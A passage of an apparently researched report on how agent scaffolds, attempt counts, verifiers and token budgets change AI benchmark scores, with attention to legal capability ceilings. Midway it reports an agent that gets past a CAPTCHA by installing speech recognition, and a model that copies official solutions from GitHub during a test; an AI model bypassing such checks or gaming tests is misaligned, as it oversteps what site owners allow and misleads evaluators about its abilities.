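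Those percentages understate the scaffold's effect, because even a large gap in scores explains only a small part of the variance in a pass-or-fail result. If two scaffolds, used equally often, score 56% and 84%, the average is 70% and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The part due to the scaffold is 0.14², or about 0.02, so a 28-point gap accounts for only 9% of the total. By the same arithmetic, the 0.3% that Dan and colleagues report means that the scaffolds' average scores typically lay 1.3 points from the overall mean. The models' average scores lay nearly 4 points from it. The model therefore mattered about three times as much as the scaffold in this grid, which contradicts the claim by Zhang and colleagues, at least for these models and tasks.

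BankerToolBench produced even smaller differences between scaffolds. Its 100 tasks require financial models, slide decks and reports. An AI agent acts as the verifier and marks the work on each task against about 150 criteria. Lau and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold three times. In OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose respectively, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.0, 53.2 and 52.9, and GPT-5.2 scored 54.5, 56.1 and 56.7.

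Vats and Golev tested two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen solved 48% in Goose and 50% in each of the other two scaffolds. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. A second tally in the paper has slightly fewer successes and would make the largest gap 10 points instead of 8. The scaffolds had nearly identical instructions, so we can learn little from the comparison about how much their usual prompts affect results.

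A February 2026 comparison by METR addresses the common suspicion that independent testers underrate models by not using the developers' own products. METR normally uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Before each action, Triframe has the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex. It measured the **time horizon**, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need.

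METR resampled its results at random many times to see how much chance might matter. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, which is almost exactly even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may be slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. METR had also read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did badly and rescored correct answers that the scoring program had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks.

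The scaffolds may still differ by an amount too small for the test to detect. METR also thinks that Claude Code and Codex might do moderately better with prompts that discouraged giving up early, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might gain more from that scaffold. But Claude Code and Codex gave no clear advantage over general-purpose scaffolds, even though they are elaborate products tuned for their developers' models.

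### Why the results disagree

Weak baselines explain some of the largest gaps. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and point out that its general scaffold makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. GPT-5's 12% in that scaffold seems to reflect a bad fit more than what an agent could do with ordinary tools. They also found that Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench in Claude Code compared with the leaderboard's scaffolds. METR compared Claude Code with a loop that already worked well and found no gain.

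A simple scaffold can perform well. mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only a command line, came within two points of the best scaffold for each of the three models in the grid. The scaffolds that substantially lowered scores forced the model to work in an awkward way, lacked something the task needed, or broke down.

The effect of a scaffold also depends on the type of task. Programming tasks usually come with a command line and tests that the agent can run, so a capable model can make up for much of what a scaffold lacks. GAIA's questions require the agent to use the web, where the choice between a browser and a search tool may determine whether it finds the answer. In BankerToolBench, the test environment gave every scaffold the same data tools and office software. The models lacked knowledge of banking conventions, which planning and retrying can't supply, and their scores rose significantly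 when Lau and colleagues added some of those conventions to the prompt.

But task type cannot be the whole explanation, because SWE-bench Verified is a programming test and Epoch AI found gaps of 11 and 15 points there. The models in that comparison date from 2025 and those in Dan and colleagues' grid from 2026, so the difference could also be explained by Starace's prediction that better models would no longer need a good scaffold. His own results support that prediction only on the easier questions, where, with crashed runs left out, the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

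A likely reason is that a strong model finishes an easy task in almost any scaffold, so the scaffold can affect the score only on tasks near the model's limit. The grid supports this. Kimi K3's gap was 1.7 points over all tasks and 7.8 on the hard ones, and Inkling's rose from 7.5 to nearly 22. These figures are rough, because there were only 51 hard tasks, chosen partly because models had failed them. A test meant to separate legal models from illegal ones has to contain tasks near their limit, so small gaps on a test where most models score above 95% are poor evidence that the scaffold will not matter for a legal ceiling. The best evidence that it will not matter is BankerToolBench, where scores were in the fifties and still barely changed.

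Small samples can hide a real effect or produce a false one. Suppose three scaffolds are equally good and a model solves half its tasks in each. With 50 tasks per scaffold and independent results, the best and worst scores will still differ by about 12 points on average. If every scaffold is tested on the same tasks, and the task explains a third of the variance, the difference falls to about 10 points. The gaps of 2 and 8 points that Vats and Golev found are no larger than chance would produce. But their estimate for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the true effect could still be as large as Epoch AI's.

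Pairs of leaderboard scores have a different weakness, because the two runs may differ in much more than the scaffold. Opus 4.5's 45.9% and 55.4% did not come from a controlled experiment, and the budgets, time limits and network access may not have matched. Network access alone could matter a great deal on this test. Dan and colleagues report that, on the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, a leading model copied the official solution from GitHub, the site that hosts the programs, in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks are nearly 16% of the test, more than the gap between Opus 4.5's two scores. Claude Code includes web tools, so if they were on during that run, copying could account for part of its lead.

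The same caution applies to Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the public scaffold SWE-agent and 72–75% in xAI's own, according to reports that Zhang and colleagues collected. Such reports can also differ in the programming interface that connects the software to the model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI credits its newer interface with a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between interfaces on a customer-service test. A tester also should not rely on a range quoted for "Claude Opus 4/4.5", because those are two models and some of the range will reflect the newer one's greater ability.

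Each of these explanations removes some of the disagreement, but none justifies assuming a small effect in advance. Starace suggests running the test with at least one alternative scaffold, which takes little effort compared with the consequences of being wrong. If the two scores are close, the tester has some reassurance that neither scaffold is badly at fault, though both could share a flaw. If they are far apart, the tester should be able to find the reason in the logs. A crash, a missing tool and a poor plan need different repairs, and only a poor plan might be evidence about the model.

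### Cost, and how it turns back into capability

Scaffolds that produce similar scores can differ greatly in cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in some cases, moving from the general scaffold on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to a specialised one made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimated that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so in those cases the change was equivalent to about two years of progress. They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after allowing for price and for the test.

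Dan and colleagues found the model more important, but they studied a different question. Gundlach and colleagues measured accuracy at a given price, across many tests and against a baseline that was often weak. They acknowledge that another baseline would have given different results. Most of the specialised scaffolds ran on only one test, so it is also hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy test. Specialised scaffolds also do not always save money. In the leaderboard's original study, the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, though usually less accurate.

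Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but the Goose count probably leaves something out. With Qwen, Goose's total works out at about 750 tokens per turn. A scaffold normally sends the model its instructions and the record so far on every turn, and these alone should exceed that. Goose also reported only a single total, while the counts for the other two scaffolds, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, included text that the model's provider had stored and reused. The study counted tokens in the same way for those two, and the difference between them was 1.4-fold for Qwen and 1.8-fold for MiniMax.

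Other comparisons show differences of about that size. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, for nearly the same score. GPT-5.2 took an average of 1,771 seconds on a banking task in OpenHands and 977 in OpenCode, and scored slightly lower in OpenHands.

Token use matters for a ceiling because a test needs a token limit. If a regulator allowed Kimi K3 two million tokens per task, it would probably cut off many more runs in mini-swe-agent than in Pi, and the difference in token use would become a difference in score. METR checked for this problem after giving Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per task. It plotted what the score would have been at lower limits, counting runs still unfinished at each limit as failures. In Claude Code, the curve had not clearly levelled off, which suggested that more tokens might help. METR repeated the measurement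 with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

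## Using one scaffold for all models or fitting one to each

The simplest policy for a tester is to use a **reference scaffold**, one published scaffold left unchanged for every model. All models then work with the same prompts, tools and limits, and anyone can repeat the test. But if a developer trained its model with different tools, the model may score well below what its users get from it. The alternative is a **fitted scaffold**, designed or tuned for one model or one set of tasks. Its scores usually come closer to what the model can do, but the people tuning it may build in knowledge of the test.

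Fitting a scaffold to a model is much less risky than fitting it to a test. If a developer trained its model to reread its earlier reasoning, a scaffold can keep that reasoning available without giving the model any information about the tasks. But if the scaffold includes a list of strategies for the tasks, the score partly measures the skill of whoever wrote the list.

### The ARC-AGI-3 case

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that ten members of the public tried each game and that every game the foundation kept was solved by at least two of them.

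If a good human player needs *h* moves for a level and the model takes *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for completing it, with a small bonus for beating the human. A model that takes 100 moves where the human takes 10 earns 1%. A model could therefore total 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more moves than the human, or by matching the human on about five-eighths of the levels (later levels count for more) and failing the rest, so the total is not the share of games solved. ARC Prize finds that leading models are closer to the second pattern, because once they have worked out a game they usually play it about as efficiently as people.

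ARC Prize runs the test with two scaffolds. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model sees the grid, replies with a move, and can read its own replies on later turns. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move and removes the oldest part of the conversation when it grows too long. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features for each model. For GPT-6 Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next and uses "compaction", which summarises a long conversation so it can continue.

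On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, ARC Prize published scores for the model of 62.7% with the Standard harness at max reasoning effort and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at high. Astra also scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter at max and 54.8% with the Standard harness at high. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter therefore raised the score by 36 points at max and 45 at high. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% means little, but a gap of 36 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

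ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every developer's model gets the same interface, with all the information it needs to solve the game, and must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had challenged this approach in July. OpenAI trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation. The official scaffold kept GPT-5.6 Sol's past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious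 interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra on unpublished games later showed a large gap in the same direction.

The Standard harness may not have been fully neutral either. According to The Decoder, the July dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's interface for Claude.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported only the model's higher score. It opens by claiming that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and a table compares that figure with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote states that Astra ran in OpenAI's own scaffold, with two changed settings that "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but doesn't mention that the other two models ran in a different scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*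 acknowledges that TNW had repeated the comparison with Sol without the caveat. Astra leads Sol by 92 points in OpenAI's table. The lead is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from the change of scaffold and effort setting.

Suppose a law bans any model that scores above 80% on this test. Astra is legal with the Standard harness, where it scores 17 points below the limit. With the Provider Adapter, it is illegal at every effort setting, including "none". Any ceiling between 63% and 96% produces the same contradiction.

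For a law about what a model can do, the ban is the better verdict. TNW points out that the adapter relies on documented features any developer can use, and those features contain nothing about the games. The Standard score usefully measures how well a model does without its usual memory, but someone misusing Astra would have no reason to turn that memory off.

### Scaffolds that know the test

To show how well a scaffold can score without using the model, the foundation released one that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. Its paper warns against two less blatant forms of the same problem: scaffolds made by someone who has seen the test games, and scaffolds that contain general strategies for this type of game.

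The foundation also hired researchers to build general scaffolds of this kind around three public games, then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no scaffold and 97.1% with one named after Duke. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the performance of such scaffolds on games their designers have seen does not carry over to new ones.

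The example supports a weaker conclusion, because TR87 isn't one of the three games either. By the paper's account, the scaffold transferred almost perfectly to one new game and not at all to another. That is still a problem for a regulator, because the score would depend heavily on which games the test included. The paper's other inference is better supported. Opus could score 97.1% with the scaffold, so it could read the grid and use the interface, and an inability to do either doesn't explain why it scored zero without the scaffold.

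A scaffold's results on public games are a poor guide to its results on hidden ones. In its notes on a 2026 competition, ARC Prize mentions an entrant who found this, and an entry whose best run had all its extra components switched off. The foundation's paper says the public games are the easier set, but its later testing policy says they are harder than the set used for Sol and Astra's official scores. Sol's 38.3% on the public games therefore can't be fairly compared with Astra's 99.9%.

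A scaffold can also give a model tools without giving it a strategy. ARC Prize ran Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it write and execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize counts such a result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter. But Astra wrote the useful code, so a regulator should attribute most of the result to the model.

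What counts as outside help also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from scaffolds will move into the developers' own services, as chain of thought did when OpenAI built it into its o1 model. The paper also says that the official leaderboard will use no "harness", but by September ARC Prize was reporting results with two. A statute that named a reference scaffold would need some way to keep up with such changes.

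### When the best scaffold depends on the model

If every scaffold raised or lowered all models' scores by the same amount, a reference scaffold would at least rank the models correctly. It fails to do so when there is **interaction**, meaning that a scaffold's effect differs from one model to another. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for interaction in *Finding the Right Fit* by running five models in four scaffolds on three sets of tasks. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, for a total of 66 combinations. Their clearest example of interaction comes from 63 hard command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.

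| Model | OpenHands | Pi | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | −27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | +11.1 |
| Claude's lead in points | +7.9 | −30.2 | −38.1 |

Claude's lead shifts by 38 points between scaffolds, and a tester who used only OpenHands would rank the models in the opposite order from one who used only Pi. In the other two scaffolds, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen, Claude trailed by 17 and 13 points. Without an interaction between model and scaffold, changing the scaffold would change both models' scores by the same amount, and the lead would stay constant.

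Each score comes from one run per task. Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, which could easily be chance, because there are so few tasks in total that the standard error of the difference is about nine points. Its deficit in Pi is 19 tasks, which chance explains much less well. The results are therefore good evidence that the gap between the two models depends on the scaffold, but weaker evidence that their order reverses. The table also shows the widest of many contrasts, so it probably exaggerates how much the scaffold's effect differs between models.

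Differences in the models' behavior explain some of the interaction. Pi sets no time limit on commands. This suits Astra, which sets its own limit on more than half of them, but Kimi K3 often sets none. On one image-editing task in Pi, Kimi started a program in a way that left it waiting indefinitely for input. Pi returned nothing, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but that scaffold stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the problem and passed.

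OpenHands has the opposite fault for Kimi. It ends a run when the model repeats a failing action. Of the 55 runs it ended this way, 48 were Kimi's, each because Kimi kept leaving a required field out of an editing command. Kimi avoided the error with openJiuwen's separate tools for writing and editing. A tester could fix all of these faults without knowing anything about the tasks, and the score would then be closer to what the model can do.

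Some interventions are harder to classify. In one web task, Astra met a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out automated visitors, and in three scaffolds it stopped and asked the user to solve the check. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent a stock message telling the model to continue. Astra then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the check and completed the task. The message gave no hint about how to do this, so Astra had the ability in all three runs. Even so, a developer might well prefer a model that hands such a check back to the user.

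Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three sets of tasks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Li and colleagues had assembled that agent themselves, and on two of the sets they had it tell the model how much time was left, which may have helped. For each of the other four models, the best scaffold varied across the sets, so a scaffold that suits a model on one test may not be the best for it on another.

The developer's own product doesn't reliably produce a model's best score either. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two sets but trailed OpenHands by nearly 8 points on Terminal-Bench 4, and Codex was never the best for Astra. METR's comparison had a similar result.

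### Weaker models and unfamiliar tools

Weaker models may depend more on the scaffold, a finding for which Li and colleagues cite *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026). *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports an extreme case with a small model, using a scaffold designed for models that run on a personal computer. A Gemma model with about two billion weights scored 0.821 in this scaffold, on a scale of 0 to 1, and 0.271 in the best of three others. In those three, 53 of the model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although the budget allowed at least ninety. Mingbird checks whether the requested files exist and work before it accepts the model's signal that it has finished.

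Wang and Huang designed both the scaffold and the tasks, so the comparison favours their scaffold. They also ran a better-controlled trial on 18 tasks they had not used to design the scaffold. Turning off most of the completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 points (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246), so at least that part of the benefit does not come from knowing the test tasks in advance.

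Li and colleagues' own scores support the pattern only in part. On TUA-Bench, which covers general work at the command line, the best and worst of the four shared scaffolds were 5 points apart for Astra, 7 for Claude, and 9 to 14 for the other three models. On Terminal-Bench 4, the gap was largest for Claude, at 27 points, and smallest for the weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 6. DeepSeek never solved more than six of the 63 tasks, so a bad scaffold could not lower its score by much.

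Training can make a model perform better in one scaffold than in others. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained in a minimal scaffold got much worse when their tools changed. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model through several scaffolds. The model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its developer's own scaffold, and 22.6 in Codex, probably because it had already learned Qwen Code's conventions but not those of Codex.

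If so, a model's low score in a reference scaffold may reflect unfamiliarity with the scaffold, which outsiders could remove with some extra training, at least if the developer has published the weights. The extra training changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new model. But a phrase like "can easily be modified to exhibit" seems meant to cover this sort of change.

### What to disclose, and which choice suits which purpose

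Zhang and colleagues argue that agents' scores on long tasks are not a valid way to compare models unless the tester discloses the scaffold. People read such a score as a fact about the model, a sign of the field's progress, or the performance of an agent they could deploy. They argue that only the last reading is well defined. Adding more benchmarks does not solve the problem, since each comes with its own undisclosed scaffold and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. They would accept a comparison that uses one disclosed scaffold for all models, or one that tests every model in several scaffolds and reports how often the ranking reverses.

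Part of their supporting evidence is weak. They say the code-search helper reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, which they treat as a sign of interaction between model and scaffold. But the helper raised every model's score by 2.1 to 2.2 points. If both models had it, the gap between them changed by at most 0.1 points, so they must have been almost level without it. If only one had it, the reversal isn't evidence of interaction. They also claim that a better model cannot make up for feedback the scaffold fails to provide, but Astra partly did so in Pi by setting its own time limits.

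Despite these objections, Astra's two scores are enough to justify disclosing the scaffold. Disclosure takes little effort and lets others repeat the test. But a legal ceiling needs more than disclosure. OpenAI disclosed its scaffold in a footnote, and TNW still compared the wrong numbers. Even a reader who knows that 62.7% and 99.9% came from different scaffolds needs a rule for which score counts.

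The choice depends on the purpose of the test. Epoch AI's benchmarking staff warn in its newsletter that customising the scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing on the evaluation", which means adjusting the set-up until the score on that particular test goes up. Customising also makes models hard to compare. The staff recommend a standard scaffold such as mini-swe-agent for ranking models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. The results for Codex suggest that testers who want to find out what the best models can do should try other scaffolds as well.

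The main advantage of a reference scaffold is that it makes models easier to compare. That matters less for a capability ceiling, because whether Astra is legal doesn't depend on Claude's score. Fairness between developers still matters somewhat, but a regulator can provide it by letting every model run with the tools and memory it was trained to use. The people who fit each scaffold should work on separate tasks and never see the official ones, so that knowledge of the test doesn't influence the scaffold.

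A reference scaffold is still a good first test because it takes little work. If a model exceeds the ceiling in a plain scaffold that contains nothing about the tasks, the regulator doesn't need to fit a scaffold to it. A score below the ceiling is only a lower bound on what others could get from the model. With a ceiling of 80%, Astra's score of 62.7% should have led to a second test with its memory features switched on.

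## Deciding how many attempts to allow and which ones count

After choosing a scaffold, a tester has to decide how many times the model may try each task. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten looks much stronger when it gets ten attempts and someone keeps the one that worked than when it gets only one.

The usual measure is **pass@k**, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Making exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy result, so the tester makes a larger number, n, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

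1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success, so the whole expression is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one. The tester then averages the results over all tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds on 2 of 10 attempts at a task. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using the observed success rate of 20% to calculate 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this second method underestimates pass@5 on average, so a regulator who used it would tend to permit too much.

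### Two models with the same single-attempt score

Two invented models, A and B, both succeed on 10% of single attempts. Model A has a 10% chance on every task, while Model B has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Model C, included for contrast, has a 30% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. A model's pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ across all tasks, where p is its chance of success on one attempt at a given task.

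| Model | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 41% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| B | 10% | 34% | 45% | 50% |
| C | 15% | 42% | 49% | 50% |

A ceiling of 50% permits all three models if each gets one attempt, and bans only A if each gets ten. A tester who allows one attempt per task cannot tell A from B, however many tasks the test contains, because the difference appears only when a model tries the same task again.

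Model C scores higher than Model A when each gets one attempt, but lower when each gets ten. A similar reversal can happen when a developer trains a model by rewarding correct answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines cases where such training makes a model more reliable on single attempts but reduces the set of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. The paper therefore reports scores for several numbers of attempts, which would also be sensible for a ceiling test.

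The tester also has to match the sampling settings to k, the number of attempts, because variety helps more when the model has many attempts and only one has to succeed. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which controls how much the model's replies vary, was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

The number of attempts, k, needs a limit because, with unlimited attempts, any model with some chance of solving each task would score 100%, and so would a program that typed at random.

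### Finding the attempt that worked

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, but someone still has to identify the successful attempt. **Best-of-n** means making n attempts and submitting the one chosen by a selection rule, and the score depends heavily on the rule. With a perfect **verifier**, a check that always tells a correct attempt from a wrong one, best-of-n scores exactly pass@n, and no other rule can score higher on the same attempts. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs comes close to a perfect verifier.

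Without a verifier, the tester can have a trained judge, usually another model, rate the attempts, and then submit the highest-rated one. The score then depends on the judge, and a bad judge can do worse than picking at random. The tester can instead use **majority voting**, which submits the most common answer. As the number of attempts grows, the majority-voting score approaches the share of tasks on which the model's most common answer is right.

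*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows how much these scores can differ. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests to check each fix, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On mathematics problems without a verifier, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. When voting or a trained judge chose the answer, the score rose by less than a percentage point at best, and it levelled off at around 100 attempts.

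A newer model shows a similar gap on a very different test. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that require long web searches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 9.3% of them correctly with one attempt, and at least one of 16 attempts was right on 38.3%. The best selection rule they tried, which chose the answer with the highest self-reported confidence, reached 24.6%.

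| Model and source | Attempts | Best rule without a verifier | Perfect verifier | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S, programming (Chen and colleagues) | 100 | 44.5% | 77.5% | 33.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics (Brown and colleagues) | 100 | 40.5% | 82.9% | 42.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics (Brown and colleagues) | 10,000 | 41.4% | 98.4% | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, web search (Zhao and colleagues) | 16 | 24.6% | 38.3% | 13.7 |

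For Codex-S, a 2021 OpenAI model, the perfect verifier is the test's own scoring program. The other rule picks the attempt that the model gave the highest average probability per token. GPT-5.5 scored 34.7% on LoHoSearch with one attempt, and DeepSeek's 16 attempts beat that only if someone who already knows the answers picks which attempt counts.

Voting can even make a model less accurate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote over hundreds of attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most hard science questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives the shares for the two models as 57% and 66%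 of GPQA Diamond questions. The total score need not fall, because voting can lower accuracy a little on many questions and raise it a lot on a few.

Althoubi's own experiment compared each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning switched on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Voting cannot discard errors that agree, but reasoning also left fewer problems for a vote to get wrong. On that test, voting recovered about a quarter of the possible improvement with reasoning on or off. Althoubi also tried 280 combinations of model, test and method for giving confident answers more weight, and none clearly beat a plain vote.

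That seems to conflict with LoHoSearch, where choosing an answer by confidence beat voting, but the tasks may explain the difference. On LoHoSearch the right answer turned up in about one attempt in ten, too rarely to win many votes, and finding a page that matches every clue is a good reason for high confidence. Althoubi tested models with at most 32 billion weights on mathematics and science questions, so his result may not extend to the largest models either.

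Combining votes from different models, as *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) proposes, can help if the models make different mistakes, but the score then no longer measures a single model. No selection rule can help on a task where every attempt failed. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), giving a model extra tools for examining videos led to no additional right answers on one test, so the score from always picking a right answer when there was one stayed the same.

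### When the verifier makes mistakes

Most real verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Let T be the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If a model answers a task correctly on 10% of attempts, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, about 69% of the accepted answers will be right. On a harder task that the model answers correctly on 1% of attempts, the share falls to about 17%. More attempts do not raise either figure, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

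Repeating the verifier's check can lower the limit. In an example in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), p is 40% and a single check gives a limit of 56%. Taking the majority verdict of many checks lowers the limit to 50%, because most of the wrong answers in the example pass a single check more than half the time.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same limit in practice. They let models retry programming tasks until the code passed an ordinary set of tests, then checked it against much stricter tests. Weaker models more often passed the ordinary tests with wrong code, and several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit follows from the arithmetic and applies to any model.

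The official scoring program is a verifier too, and the chance that it accepts at least one wrong answer rises with k. Suppose a model cannot do a task, but the scorer accepts 2% of its wrong answers. Over 100 independent attempts, there is an 87% chance that the scorer accepts at least one and the test counts the task as solved. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had unreliable tests, which could give different verdicts on the same code. Removing those problems barely changed their results, but a regulator who allows many attempts should make the same check.

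### What a real user could do with ten attempts

The right number of attempts depends on whether a person using the model could recognise a success and recover from failures. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run a copy at home, see at once whether an attack works, and fail a thousand times without anyone knowing, so pass@k with a large k is a fair measure. Someone who asks for ten recipes for a dangerous chemical has to make and test each one, which takes time and may injure him. A high pass@10 then exaggerates what he can do.

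The calculation can include the risk of detection. Suppose an attack on a live network succeeds 10% of the time, and each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The chance of success within ten attempts falls from 65% without detection to 34%. If every failure alerts the defenders, it falls to 10%, the same as for a single attempt. An attacker who can build a realistic copy of the network can recover most of this loss by rehearsing, so the tester should consider what an attacker could rehearse before choosing a small k.

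Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the harm from wrong programs that passed the tests against the benefit of correct ones. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the relative harm was high enough, the best number was zero. Those numbers suit a company that wants reliable software. But a criminal may not mind many failures that mostly harm other people, so a ceiling aimed at misuse shouldn't use the same numbers.

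A test can also match a user's situation by controlling the feedback the model gets on its answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and in the other half it was told whether the answer was correct. Repeated submission raised scores on all the tests, and the feedback mattered most on SWE-Bench Pro (programming tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). A user fixing a bug may well have tests that give such feedback, but someone who needs the answer to an expert question has no answer key, so the score without feedback is closer to what that person would get.

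### The token budget

A token budget also limits how much a model may try, but within each attempt. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works, reports the effect of a larger budget in hacking tests. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time from about two hours of skilled human work to 14. Estimated progress over the past year was also about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of it.

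Splitting a token budget into several shorter attempts doesn't replace one long run. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of five million tokens each would use more in total, but on that evidence none would finish. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on tests made up only of questions, and least on tests where the model has to change files or systems step by step.

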